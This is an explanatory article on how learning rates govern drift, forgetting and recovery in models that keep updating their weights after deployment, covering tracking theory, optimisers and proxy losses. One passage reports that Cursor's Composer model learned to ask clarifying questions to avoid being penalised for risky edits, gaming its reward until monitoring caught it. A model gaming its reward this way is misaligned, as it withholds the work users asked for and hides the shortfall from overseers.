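# Learning Rates in Deployed Models That Keep Learning: Predicting Performance Drift and Limiting the Speed of Change

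## How a deployed model keeps learning, and what can drift

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. In most commercial systems, training stops before release, and every user gets the same weights until the developer issues a new version. Some systems keep changing their weights during use. They can learn a customer's vocabulary or adapt to a change in the world without waiting for the next release, but they can also get worse, or lose abilities and safety behaviour that testers had confirmed. How fast these gains and losses happen depends heavily on the learning rate, a number that controls the size of each change to the weights.

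### The update step

Training requires a single number that measures error, called the loss. For language models, the loss is usually negative log-likelihood. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

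The gradient of the loss tells the developer, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. To reduce the loss, the training program moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss at those weights, η for the learning rate and θ′ for the weights after the update.

For a model with a single weight θ and the loss L(θ) = (θ − 3)², the loss is lowest at θ = 3 and its gradient is 2(θ − 3). If the weight starts at 1, the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. At a learning rate of 1.1, the weight moves past the minimum to 5.4 and the loss rises to 5.76. Another step at 1.1 moves the weight to 0.12 and raises the loss to 8.29. The loss keeps rising with further steps, even though the gradient is correct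 each time, because the steps are too long for the curve.

Learning rates from different systems are not always directly comparable. Many training methods, such as Adam, rescale the gradient before applying it, so a learning rate of 0.01 can change the model's weights much more under one method than under another.

### Ways of learning in use

Much of what looks like learning in a chatbot does not change the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of Claude, which appears to remember its users because the software around it keeps notes in a separate database and consults them when needed. The model reads the notes as part of its prompt, and deleting them restores its earlier behaviour exactly. This kind of learning can be powerful, but the learning rate does not affect it.

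Test-time adaptation is any updating of a model's weights on the inputs it receives in use. The most cautious version is adapt-and-reset, which discards each update after one use. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) keep the model's original weights fixed and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to attach a fresh set of small trainable matrices for each prompt. Because no correct answer is available to learn from, the program trains these matrices on the text of the prompt itself, for up to five gradient steps. It discards them after the model writes its answer, so each update, good or bad, affects only that answer.

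In carry-over adaptation, the model keeps the changes from each update. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets up a simple case in which 20 facts arrive one after another, and training on each produces a weight change Δᵢ, so that θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + Δᵢ. The test questions do not repeat the facts, so whatever the model has retained must be in the weights. For comparison, the original model gets the same questions with the relevant fact in its prompt. Each update applies to weights that all the earlier updates have already altered, so an error at step 3 is still there at step 20 unless something corrects it.

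A different design confines the learning to a small memory inside the model. The memory is a set of "fast weights" W, which the system updates as it reads, while the ordinary weights stay fixed. For each token the model computes a key kᵢ, which works like an index entry, and a value vᵢ, the content to store under it. *Select-TTT* (2026) gives the standard update:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(f_W(kᵢ), vᵢ)

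This is the same gradient step as before, applied token by token, with a loss that is small when the memory f_W returns the right value for the key. Early versions needed special layers and training from scratch, and updating after every token wasted the parallel hardware that language models run on. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) addresses both problems. As *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes it, the method uses a matrix that ordinary language models already contain as the memory and updates it once per chunk of text. Fast weights count as adapt-and-reset if the operator resets them when the text ends, and as carry-over adaptation if the operator keeps them.

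Periodic retraining is the most conservative route and has the clearest commercial record. The operator collects data from use, trains a new version away from the live system, tests it and then swaps it in. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, does this unusually fast. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours for Composer, the company's coding model. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result before release. The company's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, by Cursor's count, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step. Retraining at this pace begins to resemble carry-over adaptation, except that someone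 can still stop a bad version before it reaches users.

### Why the learning rate goes up in use

Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, often uses a learning rate near 0.00001. Such a low rate works because training takes a great many steps, each averaged over many examples. A system that adapts to one prompt has time for perhaps three. In the one-weight example above, three steps move the weight from 1 to 1.00012 at a rate of 0.00001, and to about 1.12 at a rate of 0.01. Xu and colleagues note that a few updates at a conventional rate have a negligible effect on real models too, so they start from a base rate of 0.01, a thousand times higher.

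The higher learning rate removes a margin of safety when the gradient is least reliable. A gradient from a single prompt reflects quirks that a large batch of examples would average out, and a larger step changes the weights more in response to them. Xu and colleagues tested a baseline with a fixed rate, reported as 0.05, on a mixed set of tasks and measured the loss on correct answers that the models had not seen while adapting. For Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, the loss went from 2.21 with no adaptation to 2.19 after one step, 5.85 after two and 11.50 after five. Between the first and fifth steps, the probability of a typical correct token fell from about 11% to about 0.001%. On Qwen3-32B, the same baseline changed the loss only from 2.18 to 2.17 over five steps.

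A learning rate that severely damages one model may barely affect another, and improvement after one step is poor evidence that the next step will help. Xu and colleagues got much better results by training a small auxiliary network to scale the rate separately for each layer and each step. With this network, the loss for Llama 3.3 fell to 1.66 after one step and was still at 1.70 after five. The network's multipliers were largest on the first step and shrank quickly afterwards, and those for neighbouring layers could differ by orders of magnitude. Training the network required about 30,000 examples with known answers for each pairing of model and dataset, which an operator facing a new kind of input may not have.

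### Four meanings of drift

People who run these systems use "drift" for several different things, and a measurement of one can be a poor guide to another.

- Environment drift is change over time in the data or task the model faces. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, write it as p(Xₜ) ≠ p(Xₜ′): the inputs in one period follow a different distribution from those in another.
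- Displacement is the distance between the model's current weights and its weights at release. A common measure is ‖θₜ − θ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared differences over all the weights.
- Change in behaviour is a difference between what the current model and the released model do with the same inputs.
- Performance drift is change over time in how well the deployed model does, whatever the cause.

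Environment drift can cause performance drift even when a model's displacement is zero and its behaviour does not change. For example, when the legislature changes the tax rates, a model with fixed weights that answers tax questions becomes less accurate because it still uses the old rates.

The stored weights can also move without changing the model's behaviour. LoRA adds the product of two matrices, B and A, to the original weights. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A moves the stored weights a long way, but the product and every output stay the same. Anyone who tracks displacement in a LoRA system should therefore measure the product.

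A model's behaviour can change while its overall score stays the same. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, and an update corrects ten wrong answers but introduces ten new errors. Accuracy is still 80%, although a fifth of the answers have switched between right and wrong. If the new errors all concern drug doses, the overall score hides the most important change.

In one real case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had begun to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Without intervention, editing rates would have dropped steeply. The change did not show up in the reward, because the new behaviour protected it. The team noticed because it also monitored how often the model edited code, and it then changed the reward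 function.

A small displacement over the long run also doesn't guarantee good performance in the meantime. An adapt-and-reset system returns to zero displacement after every prompt, but after five steps at the fixed rate, the overlap between Llama 3.3's generated answers and the reference answers fell from 0.233 to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Plasticity and stability

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new things, and stability is its ability to keep what it learned before. Chen and colleagues define the aim of continual learning in terms of both, so the model should adapt to each new task and still do acceptably on all the earlier ones. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in performance on old tasks after training on new ones.

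The learning rate affects how far a model moves from fitting old data toward fitting new data. In the single-weight example, the weight might have settled at 3, the best value for the old data, when new data arrive for which the best value is 5. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 3.4, where the loss is 2.56 on the new data and 0.16 on the old data. One step at 0.4 moves it to 4.6, where the loss is 0.16 on the new data and 2.56 on the old data. With only one weight, no learning rate can make the model fit both sets of data well.

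In real models, which have billions of weights, the conflict is often milder. An update may leave an old skill unchanged or even improve it. Chen and colleagues call this improvement backward transfer. The trade-off still exists, but its severity depends on the model and the data, so an operator has to measure it.

Some designers try to reduce forgetting by updating different parts of a model at different speeds. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Google's Nested Learning as having fast-changing components for the immediate context, slower ones for lasting patterns, and deep layers that stay mostly fixed. Google's prototype, Hope, did better than a standard language-model design on several benchmarks. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thought the approach reduced interference with earlier learning but did not solve forgetting.

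### Products and announcements in 2026

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described current models as largely "frozen" after training, as Gaurav (2026) reported from a summit in India. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after July 2026, describes AI agents that learn from text files which the surrounding software inserts into their context, and treats nightly weight updates as a future goal. A columnist in Mint wrote in 2026 that the leading laboratories had not yet released models that update themselves. The last two accounts come from outsiders, and a laboratory could be experimenting with live updates without announcing it.

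Companies do sell periodic retraining. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a service, in public preview, for retraining downloadable models on a customer's own data, including logs of what its AI agents have done. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory connects such models to a customer's working applications and automatically retrains them on the feedback, and its customers include Nvidia and the legal-AI company Harvey. Trajectory's founders say that people stay in control of the training. Outside language models, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added a continual-learning feature to its factory-vision software for production lines where conditions change.

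Hassabis told Axios that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. By the second half of that year, no product on public sale clearly showed that this had happened.

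People also disagree about whether weight updates are necessary. A model that can hold six months of work in its prompt may be able to learn a job without them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents this case but rejects it, arguing that a store of context cannot keep growing with every user and that laboratories are wasting the experience their models gain in deployment.

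Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that all of these apply to one specific set of weights. It identifies the loss of this certification when the weights change as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. An operator who lets the weights change needs another basis for trusting the model, and has to start by choosing how fast they may change.

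## Choosing a learning rate for a changing environment

A model falls behind a changing environment if its learning rate is too low, and overreacts to random noise in the latest data if the rate is too high. Engineers working on adaptive signal filters studied this trade-off decades before language models existed, and there are now formulas for the best compromise. The formulas require estimates of how fast the environment drifts and how noisy the gradients are, and they assume a much simpler loss than a neural network has.

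### One weight following a moving target

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and the best value for that weight at update t is θ*ₜ. Let the loss be

Lₜ(θ) = (μ/2)(θ − θ*ₜ)²

Here μ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best value θ*ₜ. Environment drift moves the best value by Δ between updates. The true gradient is μ(θ − θ*ₜ), but the system estimates it from the data that has just arrived, with a random error ξₜ that has mean zero and variance σ².

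Write eₜ = θ*ₜ − θₜ for the gap between the target and the weight. After one gradient step at learning rate η, the gap becomes

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − μη)eₜ + Δ + ηξₜ

Each update closes a fraction μη of the gap between the weight and the target, while the target moves by Δ and noise shifts the weight by a random amount. The average gap e stops changing when each update closes as much as the drift adds, so that μηe = Δ. The weight then lags the target by Δ/(μη) on average, so doubling the learning rate halves the lag.

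A higher learning rate reduces the lag but increases the variance that noise adds to the gap. This variance settles at ησ²/(μ(2 − μη)), which is close to ησ²/(2μ) when the rate is low, so doubling a low rate roughly doubles the variance. The expected squared error is the squared lag plus this variance.

The learning rate η must also stay below 2/μ for the updates to be stable. Without drift or noise, each update multiplies the gap between the weight and its target by 1 − μη. When η is between 1/μ and 2/μ, the weight overshoots the target but lands closer than it started. Above 2/μ, it lands further away with every update and diverges. The earlier example with loss (θ − 3)² has μ = 2, so its threshold is 1, which is why a rate of 1.1 drove the weight away from the minimum. The noise variance also grows without limit as the rate approaches the threshold, so a system becomes erratic even at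 rates just below it.

This analysis comes from adaptive filters, simple linear models that adjust their weights continuously, for example to cancel noise in a signal. The standard method, least mean squares (LMS), is gradient descent on the squared prediction error, one sample at a time. *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter* (Widrow, McCool, Larimore and Johnson, 1976) analyses how LMS behaves with fixed and changing signals. A filter has many weights, and the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. When the weights change slowly, LMS is stable only if the learning rate times the largest curvature stays below 2 (Solo, 2019). The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate in every direction, and the model lags most in the flattest one. If the largest curvature is 1,000 times the smallest, no stable rate can bring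 the lag in the flattest direction below 500Δ.

### The best constant rate

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, give a bound that covers any number of weights and a wide class of losses. For a constant learning rate no higher than 1/(2L), the expected squared distance from the moving target satisfies, up to a constant factor,

E‖θₜ − θ*ₜ‖² ≲ (1 − μη)ᵗ‖θ₀ − θ*₀‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

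In this formula, μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction and L is the largest. The variance of the gradient noise is at most σ², and the mean squared movement of the target per update is at most Δ². The first term is the effect of the starting error, which shrinks as updates accumulate. The noise term ησ²/μ and the drift term (Δ/(μη))² remain however long the system runs.

Minimising the sum of the noise and drift terms gives the best rate:

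η* = the smaller of 1/(2L) and (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3)

Suppose μ = σ = L = 1 and Δ = 0.01, and drop the constant factor. The best rate is then about 0.058, where the noise term is 0.058 and the drift term is 0.029, for a total of 0.088. The total rises to 0.50 at a rate of 0.5, almost all from the noise term, and to 1.01 at a rate of 0.01, almost all from the drift term. Dropping the constant shifts the best rate a little. In the one-weight model, where the error can be calculated exactly, the best rate is about 0.072, which gives an error of 0.057, compared with 0.059 at a rate of 0.058. A rate within 25% of the best one increases the error very little.

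Cutler and colleagues separate two regimes by the ratio Δ/σ. When Δ/σ is at least √(μ/(16L³)), which is 0.25 in the example, drift dominates and the best rate is the cap, 1/(2L). Noise hardly matters there, because the target moves so far between updates that the model should follow as fast as it safely can. Below that threshold, the cube-root formula applies and the best rate grows more slowly than the drift. If the environment drifts eight times faster, the best rate and the error both quadruple.

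With steady drift, an operator can't escape the trade-off by collecting more examples before each update. Averaging eight examples reduces the noise in the gradient, dividing σ² by eight, but the target also moves eight times as far between updates. In the example, the best rate rises to 0.47 and the error stays at 0.088. Extra examples help only if they arrive at the same time, as they do when many users are active at once.

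The error caused by drift depends on the kind of drift as well as its size. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed, 2020) compares a target that keeps moving in one direction with one that wanders at random, so that its movements partly cancel. The drift penalty in the squared error is proportional to 1/η² for steady movement but only to 1/η for random wandering. In the paper's simulations, a tenfold increase in the rate cut the squared error about a hundredfold with steady drift and, at low rates, about tenfold with random drift.

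For random drift, the example's best rate falls to Δ/σ = 0.01, with an error of 0.02 on the same rough scale. Using the steady-drift rate of 0.058 would triple that error, but using 0.01 under steady drift would multiply the error by more than eleven, from 0.088 to 1.01. If the kind of drift is unknown, the higher rate is therefore the safer guess, at least for tracking.

Researchers often add up these errors over time as dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with a model that used the best weights at every moment. For the one-weight example at a rate of 0.058, the extra loss is about 0.03 per update, or 30 over a thousand updates, and the total keeps growing as long as the target keeps moving. More advanced optimisers do not remove this extra loss. *Minimax Optimality of Shampoo for Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves a lower limit on the tracking error for any method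 that uses only past data, over a class of drifting problems. Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales gradients with matrices, reaches the same rate of error when well tuned.

### Before, during and after a sudden shift

Suppose the target in the same example suddenly jumps by 5 units, perhaps because a customer has moved to a new product line overnight.

| Learning rate | Settled squared error before the jump | Updates needed to halve the gap | Part of the 5-unit gap left after 10 updates |
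|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 69 | 4.52 |
| 0.058 | 0.088 | 12 | 2.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.005 |

Raising the rate from 0.058 to 0.5 before the jump makes the model nearly six times worse and doesn't help it adapt sooner, because the gradients contain no information yet about where the target will go. Right after the jump, the higher rate is far better. Once the gap has closed, the higher rate is again nearly six times worse. If the shift unfolds over many updates, Δ is larger for a while, and the best rate rises and falls with it. *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift* (Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues, 2023) derives schedules for linear regression, general convex losses and non-convex losses, and similarly finds that the best schedules typically raise the rate when the data distribution shifts.

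The temporary increase can make training diverge, a risk not shown in the table. New data can change the curvature of the loss as well as the position of its minimum, so a rate that was below the divergence threshold last week may be above it now.

Cutler and colleagues propose a schedule for quickly reaching the best achievable error from a bad starting point. The rate starts at 1/(2L), stays constant for a block of updates, then moves to the midpoint between its current value and η*, and the process repeats. In the example, the rates are 0.5, 0.28, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.086. Their blocks get longer as the rate falls, but a simpler version with five updates at each rate also works well in the one-weight model. Starting 5 units from the target, it reduces the expected squared error to 0.064 after 25 updates. A constant rate of 0.058 leaves an error of about 1.6 at that point and needs nearly 100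 updates to reach 0.064. The high early rates move the weight close to the target quickly, and the lower rates then average out the noise that the high rates added.

The schedule must stop at η* and not continue to zero. Decaying to zero is a standard way to average out all the noise when the target is fixed, but when the target moves, the lag Δ/(μη) grows as the rate shrinks. For example, if μ = 1 and the rate at update t is 1/t, every past example gets equal weight, so the model sits at the average of all the targets so far, about Δt/2 behind the current one. With Δ = 0.01, it is 5 units behind after a thousand updates and keeps falling further behind.

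### Momentum and Adam

Most training programs do not use the plain update. With momentum, each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

A common choice for the momentum coefficient β is 0.9. Momentum "low-pass filters the weight updates" (Widrow and Lehr, 1990, quoted in Jin, Zheng and Guo, 2026, *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity*), which means it smooths out rapid fluctuations and keeps the slower trend. When the environment changes, though, part of each step still follows gradients computed for the old target.

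In *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) quantify the drawbacks of momentum. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plain update with noisy gradients.) At the same η, the noise term in their bound is 1/(1 − β) times larger with momentum than without it, or ten times larger at β = 0.9. Momentum can still reduce noise if the operator also lowers η, as their stability condition requires. The condition limits η to at most μ(1 − β)²/(4L²), which is 0.0025 when μ = L = 1 and β = 0.9. At that limit, the noise term shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, but the model corrects itself more slowly and lags further behind. They also prove that, within a similar limit on the rate, some delay after a shift is unavoidable and lasts for a number of updates proportional to (L/μ)/(1 − β), however the operator tunes the rate.

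Their experiments used rates well above that cautious limit. In one, a model with 100 weights tracked a target that moved 0.01 per update in random directions. At η = 0.1 and the highest noise level, the mean squared error after 5,000 updates was about 4.3 without momentum and 40.7 with β = 0.9. Momentum helped at η = 0.01, β = 0.5 and the lowest noise level, where the error was 0.34 with it and 1.04 without it.

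Much of this difference comes from the size of the steps. If the gradient stays the same, momentum builds each step up to η/(1 − β) times the gradient, so η/(1 − β) is the effective learning rate. In the low-noise runs, three settings with an effective rate of 0.1 gave similar errors. Plain updates at η = 0.1 gave 0.53, while momentum of 0.9 at η = 0.01 and momentum of 0.5 at η = 0.05 both gave 0.50. Turning on momentum of 0.9 without lowering η raises the effective rate tenfold, so any limit on the learning rate should apply to the effective rate. Jin and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about momentum, but their theory keeps β below a fixed multiple of the learning rate, so at low rates momentum is too small to cause much delay.

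After a sudden shift, the operator can clear the stored step so that old gradients stop influencing new updates. Sahu and colleagues suggest doing this when new gradients conflict with the direction of the stored step for several updates in a row, but they have not proved that the rule works.

Adam adds a second kind of memory by keeping a running average of recent gradients, controlled by β₁. It also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, averaged over a period set by β₂. Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt or Forget*, derive error bounds for Adam under drift and test the predictions on a linear problem and three non-convex ones, including a small neural network. Adam tracked better than plain SGD when noise was high and drift was low, but worse when drift was high and noise was low. *Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*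 (2026) reports that a small β₁ and a large β₂ lowered prediction error on a drifting regression problem, while the usual β₁ of 0.9 made predictions worse. If sudden changes are likely, lowering β₁ to shorten the gradient memory is a sensible first adjustment.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The bound assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single minimum and curves upward by at least μ in every direction. A neural network's loss has many minima and many nearly flat directions. As μ approaches zero, the drift term (Δ/(μη))² grows without limit, so the bound stops being useful. The largest curvature L also changes as the weights move, which changes the highest safe learning rate. This matters for forecasting how much a language model forgets. The predicted trade-off between noise and drift seems to hold more widely than the bound does. It appeared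 in the non-convex tests of Adam and SGD, although those used small artificial problems.

A second assumption is that the gradients are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero. If the gradient has a constant error b, the one-weight model settles around a point b/μ away from the true target. Lowering the learning rate does not remove this offset, and raising it makes the model reach the wrong point sooner. Systems that learn from a proxy loss instead of correct answers often have this problem.

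Bias can also come from the model's own influence on its data. A lending model, for example, may change who applies for loans. Cutler and colleagues extend their bounds to such cases, but there the model tracks an equilibrium, meaning weights that are best for the data they produce. Other weights might produce better data and a lower loss.

The bound also describes an average over many runs, but a deployed model runs only once. Cutler and colleagues give a version for a single run, which holds at any chosen update with probability 1 − δ if extreme drift and noise are rare enough. This version multiplies the noise and drift terms by ln(e/δ) and another constant. For 99% confidence, ln(e/δ) is about 5.6, so an operator who needs a reliable ceiling on the error should plan for several times the average.

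### Estimating drift and noise from a stream

The noise is the easier of the two to measure. The operator freezes the weights, computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of n examples from one short period, and calculates

σ² ≈ Σ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² / (n − 1)

where ḡ is the average gradient. If each update averages b independent examples, the operator divides the result by b.

To estimate Δ, the operator can fit the model separately to data from successive periods and measure how far the best weights move. *Adaptive Sequential Machine Learning* (2019) estimates the change between each pair of neighbouring periods and averages the results. *Adaptive Sequential Stochastic Optimization* (2016) uses such an estimate to choose how many samples each period needs to reach a target accuracy. Two fits will differ somewhat even when nothing has drifted, because they use different examples. To correct for this,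 the operator can fit the model to two equal-sized samples from the same period and subtract the squared distance between those fits from the squared distance between periods.

Comparing fits at several intervals also shows whether the drift is steady or random. If Δ is 0.01, the best weights move about 1 unit in 100 updates under steady drift and typically about 0.1 under random drift.

Different weights can give the same outputs in a neural network, as with LoRA, so distances between fitted weights are hard to interpret. Sahu, Hogan and Wells avoided this problem in their neural-network test by measuring the tracking error in the predictions. Another option is to fit only a small part of the model, such as its last layer, where the best weights are easier to compare.

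A different approach sets the rate directly from the gradients. Miyaguchi and Kajino (2019), in *Cogra*, build on an earlier method whose rate for a single weight is

η = g² / (h · v)

Here g is the average gradient, v is the average squared gradient and h is the curvature, all estimated from recent data. Far from the target, the gradients are similar, so g² is close to v and the rate approaches 1/h. Near the target, they mostly cancel and the rate falls towards zero. The earlier method is risky in deployment because the longer the environment stays stable, the more past data it averages over, and it therefore reacts slowly when a change comes. Miyaguchi and Kajino replaced the estimator with one that shortens its memory when the average starts to move. In a simulation, this cut the error in the estimated average gradient by 60%. They report that Cogra reduced prediction loss by 16–67% on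 real-world datasets.

When correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, an operator can skip both estimates and test learning rates on recent data instead. Fujimoto and Nishi (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Shape the Measured Benefit of Online Adaptation*, tested this approach on small forecasting models that predicted electricity use, transformer temperatures and building-sensor readings. They held back the most recent fifth of the data collected before deployment and replayed it as if it were live. They tried ten learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.1 and deployed the one with the lowest error. They scored each prediction before the model learned from the answer. This order is essential, because when they let the model train on answers that it would later have to predict, adaptation appeared to produce a 24% gain in one setting where it really caused a 16% loss.

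The choice of learning rate mattered more than the choice of optimiser in one study, which compared 360 runs of each optimiser with the same models left unchanged. With Adam at its usual default rate of 0.001, adaptation made the forecasts worse in 174 runs, by up to 46.5%. At rates of 0.01 and above, it did so in all 360. With rehearsed rates, Adam did worse than the unchanged model in only 4 runs, and by at most 1.3%. It also beat SGD with momentum in 310 runs, although SGD with momentum had looked much safer at the default rate.

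The damage from a high rate also grew over time. On the longest stream, Adam at 0.01 had an average error of 0.32 in the first quarter and 0.78 in the last, while the unchanged model's error was 0.09. In the convex theory, the error settles if the rate is stable, but here it kept rising, so a short trial would have understated the harm. Rehearsal tended to choose lower rates for streams with more updates, which suggests that a safe rate depends partly on how many updates will use it.

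Rehearsal can also fail, because the held-back data come from the calmer period before the drift, and a rate that performs best there can become unstable later. That probably explains the 7 runs in which SGD with momentum did up to 4.6% worse than no adaptation despite using a rehearsed rate. Fujimoto and Nishi also tried a more cautious rule, which picks the lowest rate whose rehearsal error is within 2% of the best. It eliminated all such losses in their tests, but reduced the improvement by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

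## Learning from unlabelled inputs: when a higher rate helps and when the model collapses

The formulas for tracking a moving target assume gradients that are right on average. Deployed systems often lack such gradients because users rarely supply correct answers. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract does not usually provide a correct summary for it to learn from. A system that adapts to such inputs has to minimise a proxy loss, which it can compute without knowing the correct answer. A higher learning rate makes the system improve sooner if the proxy's gradient agrees with the gradient of the true loss, but does damage sooner if they disagree.

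Most systems use one of two proxies. Language models usually minimise the negative log-likelihood of the prompt itself, as in the per-prompt method of Xu and colleagues. Image classifiers usually minimise entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the model assigns to class k. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and complete certainty has zero. Entropy is a reasonable proxy for error because confident predictions are more often right. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.93 between prediction entropy and accuracy across batches of images for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text.

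### What one step does to the answer

Let x be the prompt and y the correct answer, which the system never sees. Write g_x for the gradient of the prompt's log-probability and g_y for the gradient of the answer's log-probability given the prompt. One update on the prompt moves the weights by ηg_x. Xu and colleagues expand the effect on the answer as

log P_θ′(y | x) = log P_θ(y | x) + η⟨g_x, g_y⟩ + terms in η²

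The inner product ⟨g_x, g_y⟩ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is positive when weight changes that make the prompt more likely also tend to make the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_x = (3, 1) and g_y = (1, 2). The inner product is 5, so a rate of 0.01 raises the answer's log-probability by about 0.05, which makes the answer about 5% more likely. If g_y is (−1, 2) instead, the inner product is −1 and the same rate lowers the log-probability by 0.01. A rate ten times higher makes either change ten times larger. When the inner product is negative, no small step on this prompt helps.

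The terms in η² limit the benefit even when the inner product is positive. If they come to −50η² in the first example, the total change in log-probability is 5η − 50η². The largest gain is then 0.125, at a rate of 0.05. A rate of 0.1 gives no gain, and a rate of 0.2 lowers the log-probability by 1, which cuts the answer's probability to 37% of its original value. Gradients and the best rate differ from prompt to prompt, so a rate tuned on one set of prompts can be harmful on others.

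The probability of an answer y given a prompt x is P(x, y)/P(x), and adaptation raises P(x) by design. If P(x) rises by 20%, P(x, y) must rise by at least 20%, or the answer becomes less likely given the prompt. Minimizing the prompt loss does not guarantee this.

Alignment therefore depends on how closely the prompt relates to the answer. Xu and colleagues found clear and stable gains from their learned rates on news summaries and on questions about a supplied passage, where the prompt contains most of the needed information. Gains were smaller and less reliable on open questions, where a fixed rate also did much more harm. After five steps at a fixed rate of 0.05, the overlap between a three-billion-weight Llama model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.708 to 0.653 on passage questions, but from 0.277 to 0.029 on open questions.

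### How alignment limits recovery

In a system that carries its updates over, the main practical question is how long the model takes to recover after its inputs change. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, answer it with two numbers that describe the proxy. Let ψ be the proxy loss and ℓ the true loss. They assume that, near the released weights,

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

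The alignment strength α measures how much of the true gradient the proxy gradient contains. The bias ζ allows for a constant amount of misdirection. A perfect proxy has α = 1 and ζ = 0.

They define recovery complexity as the number of updates after a shift until the chance of exceeding a target error ε falls to a chosen level δ and stays there. If ζ = 0 and the inputs are independent, the recovery time is of the order

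1/(Bα²ε)

where B is the number of inputs in each batch. They prove that no method that sees only noisy proxy gradients can do better than this order. They also prove that plain gradient descent at a well-chosen constant rate achieves it, apart from a logarithmic factor that grows with the size of the shift. A more sophisticated optimiser can therefore gain little under these assumptions. Better alignment gains much more.

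Weak alignment slows recovery in two ways, which is why α appears squared. Each step makes progress in proportion to ηα, so halving α halves the progress at a given rate. Gradient noise then does more harm relative to that progress, so the operator has to halve the rate as well, and recovery takes about four times as long. In a simulation with one weight and batches of 16, recovery took 322 updates at α = 0.05, 77 at 0.1, 19 at 0.2 and 4 at 0.5. With α fixed at 0.2, raising the batch size from 1 to 16 cut recovery from about 324 updates to 19.

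Recovery time also limits how often the system can handle a change in its environment. If the data shift every 1,000 updates and recovery takes 77, the system may miss its target during nearly 8% of updates because it is still recovering, in addition to the failure chance δ the operator has accepted. If the data shift every 77 updates, the system may never fully recover before the next shift.

When the proxy is biased, some error can remain however long the system runs. For independent inputs, Zhou and colleagues bound the expected excess error after t − 1 updates by

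(1 − 2ηαμ)ᵗ⁻¹E₁ + ζ/(2αμ) + (Lη/(4αμ))(G² + σ²/B)

E₁ is the excess error just after the shift, G is a limit on the size of the gradient, and σ² is the noise variance for a single input. The constants μ and L describe the curvature of the losses, as before. Raising the learning rate shrinks the first term faster but increases the last one. The middle term, ζ/(2αμ), does not depend on the learning rate, batch size or number of updates, so changing them cannot remove it.

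The one-weight model has a similar floor, because a constant error b in the gradient makes the weight settle b/μ from its target. If the proxy gradient also contains only a fraction α of the true gradient, the distance becomes b/(αμ), so weak alignment also magnifies bias. With μ = 1 and b = 0.1, the weight settles 0.1 units away when α = 1 and 0.5 units away when α = 0.2, at any stable rate.

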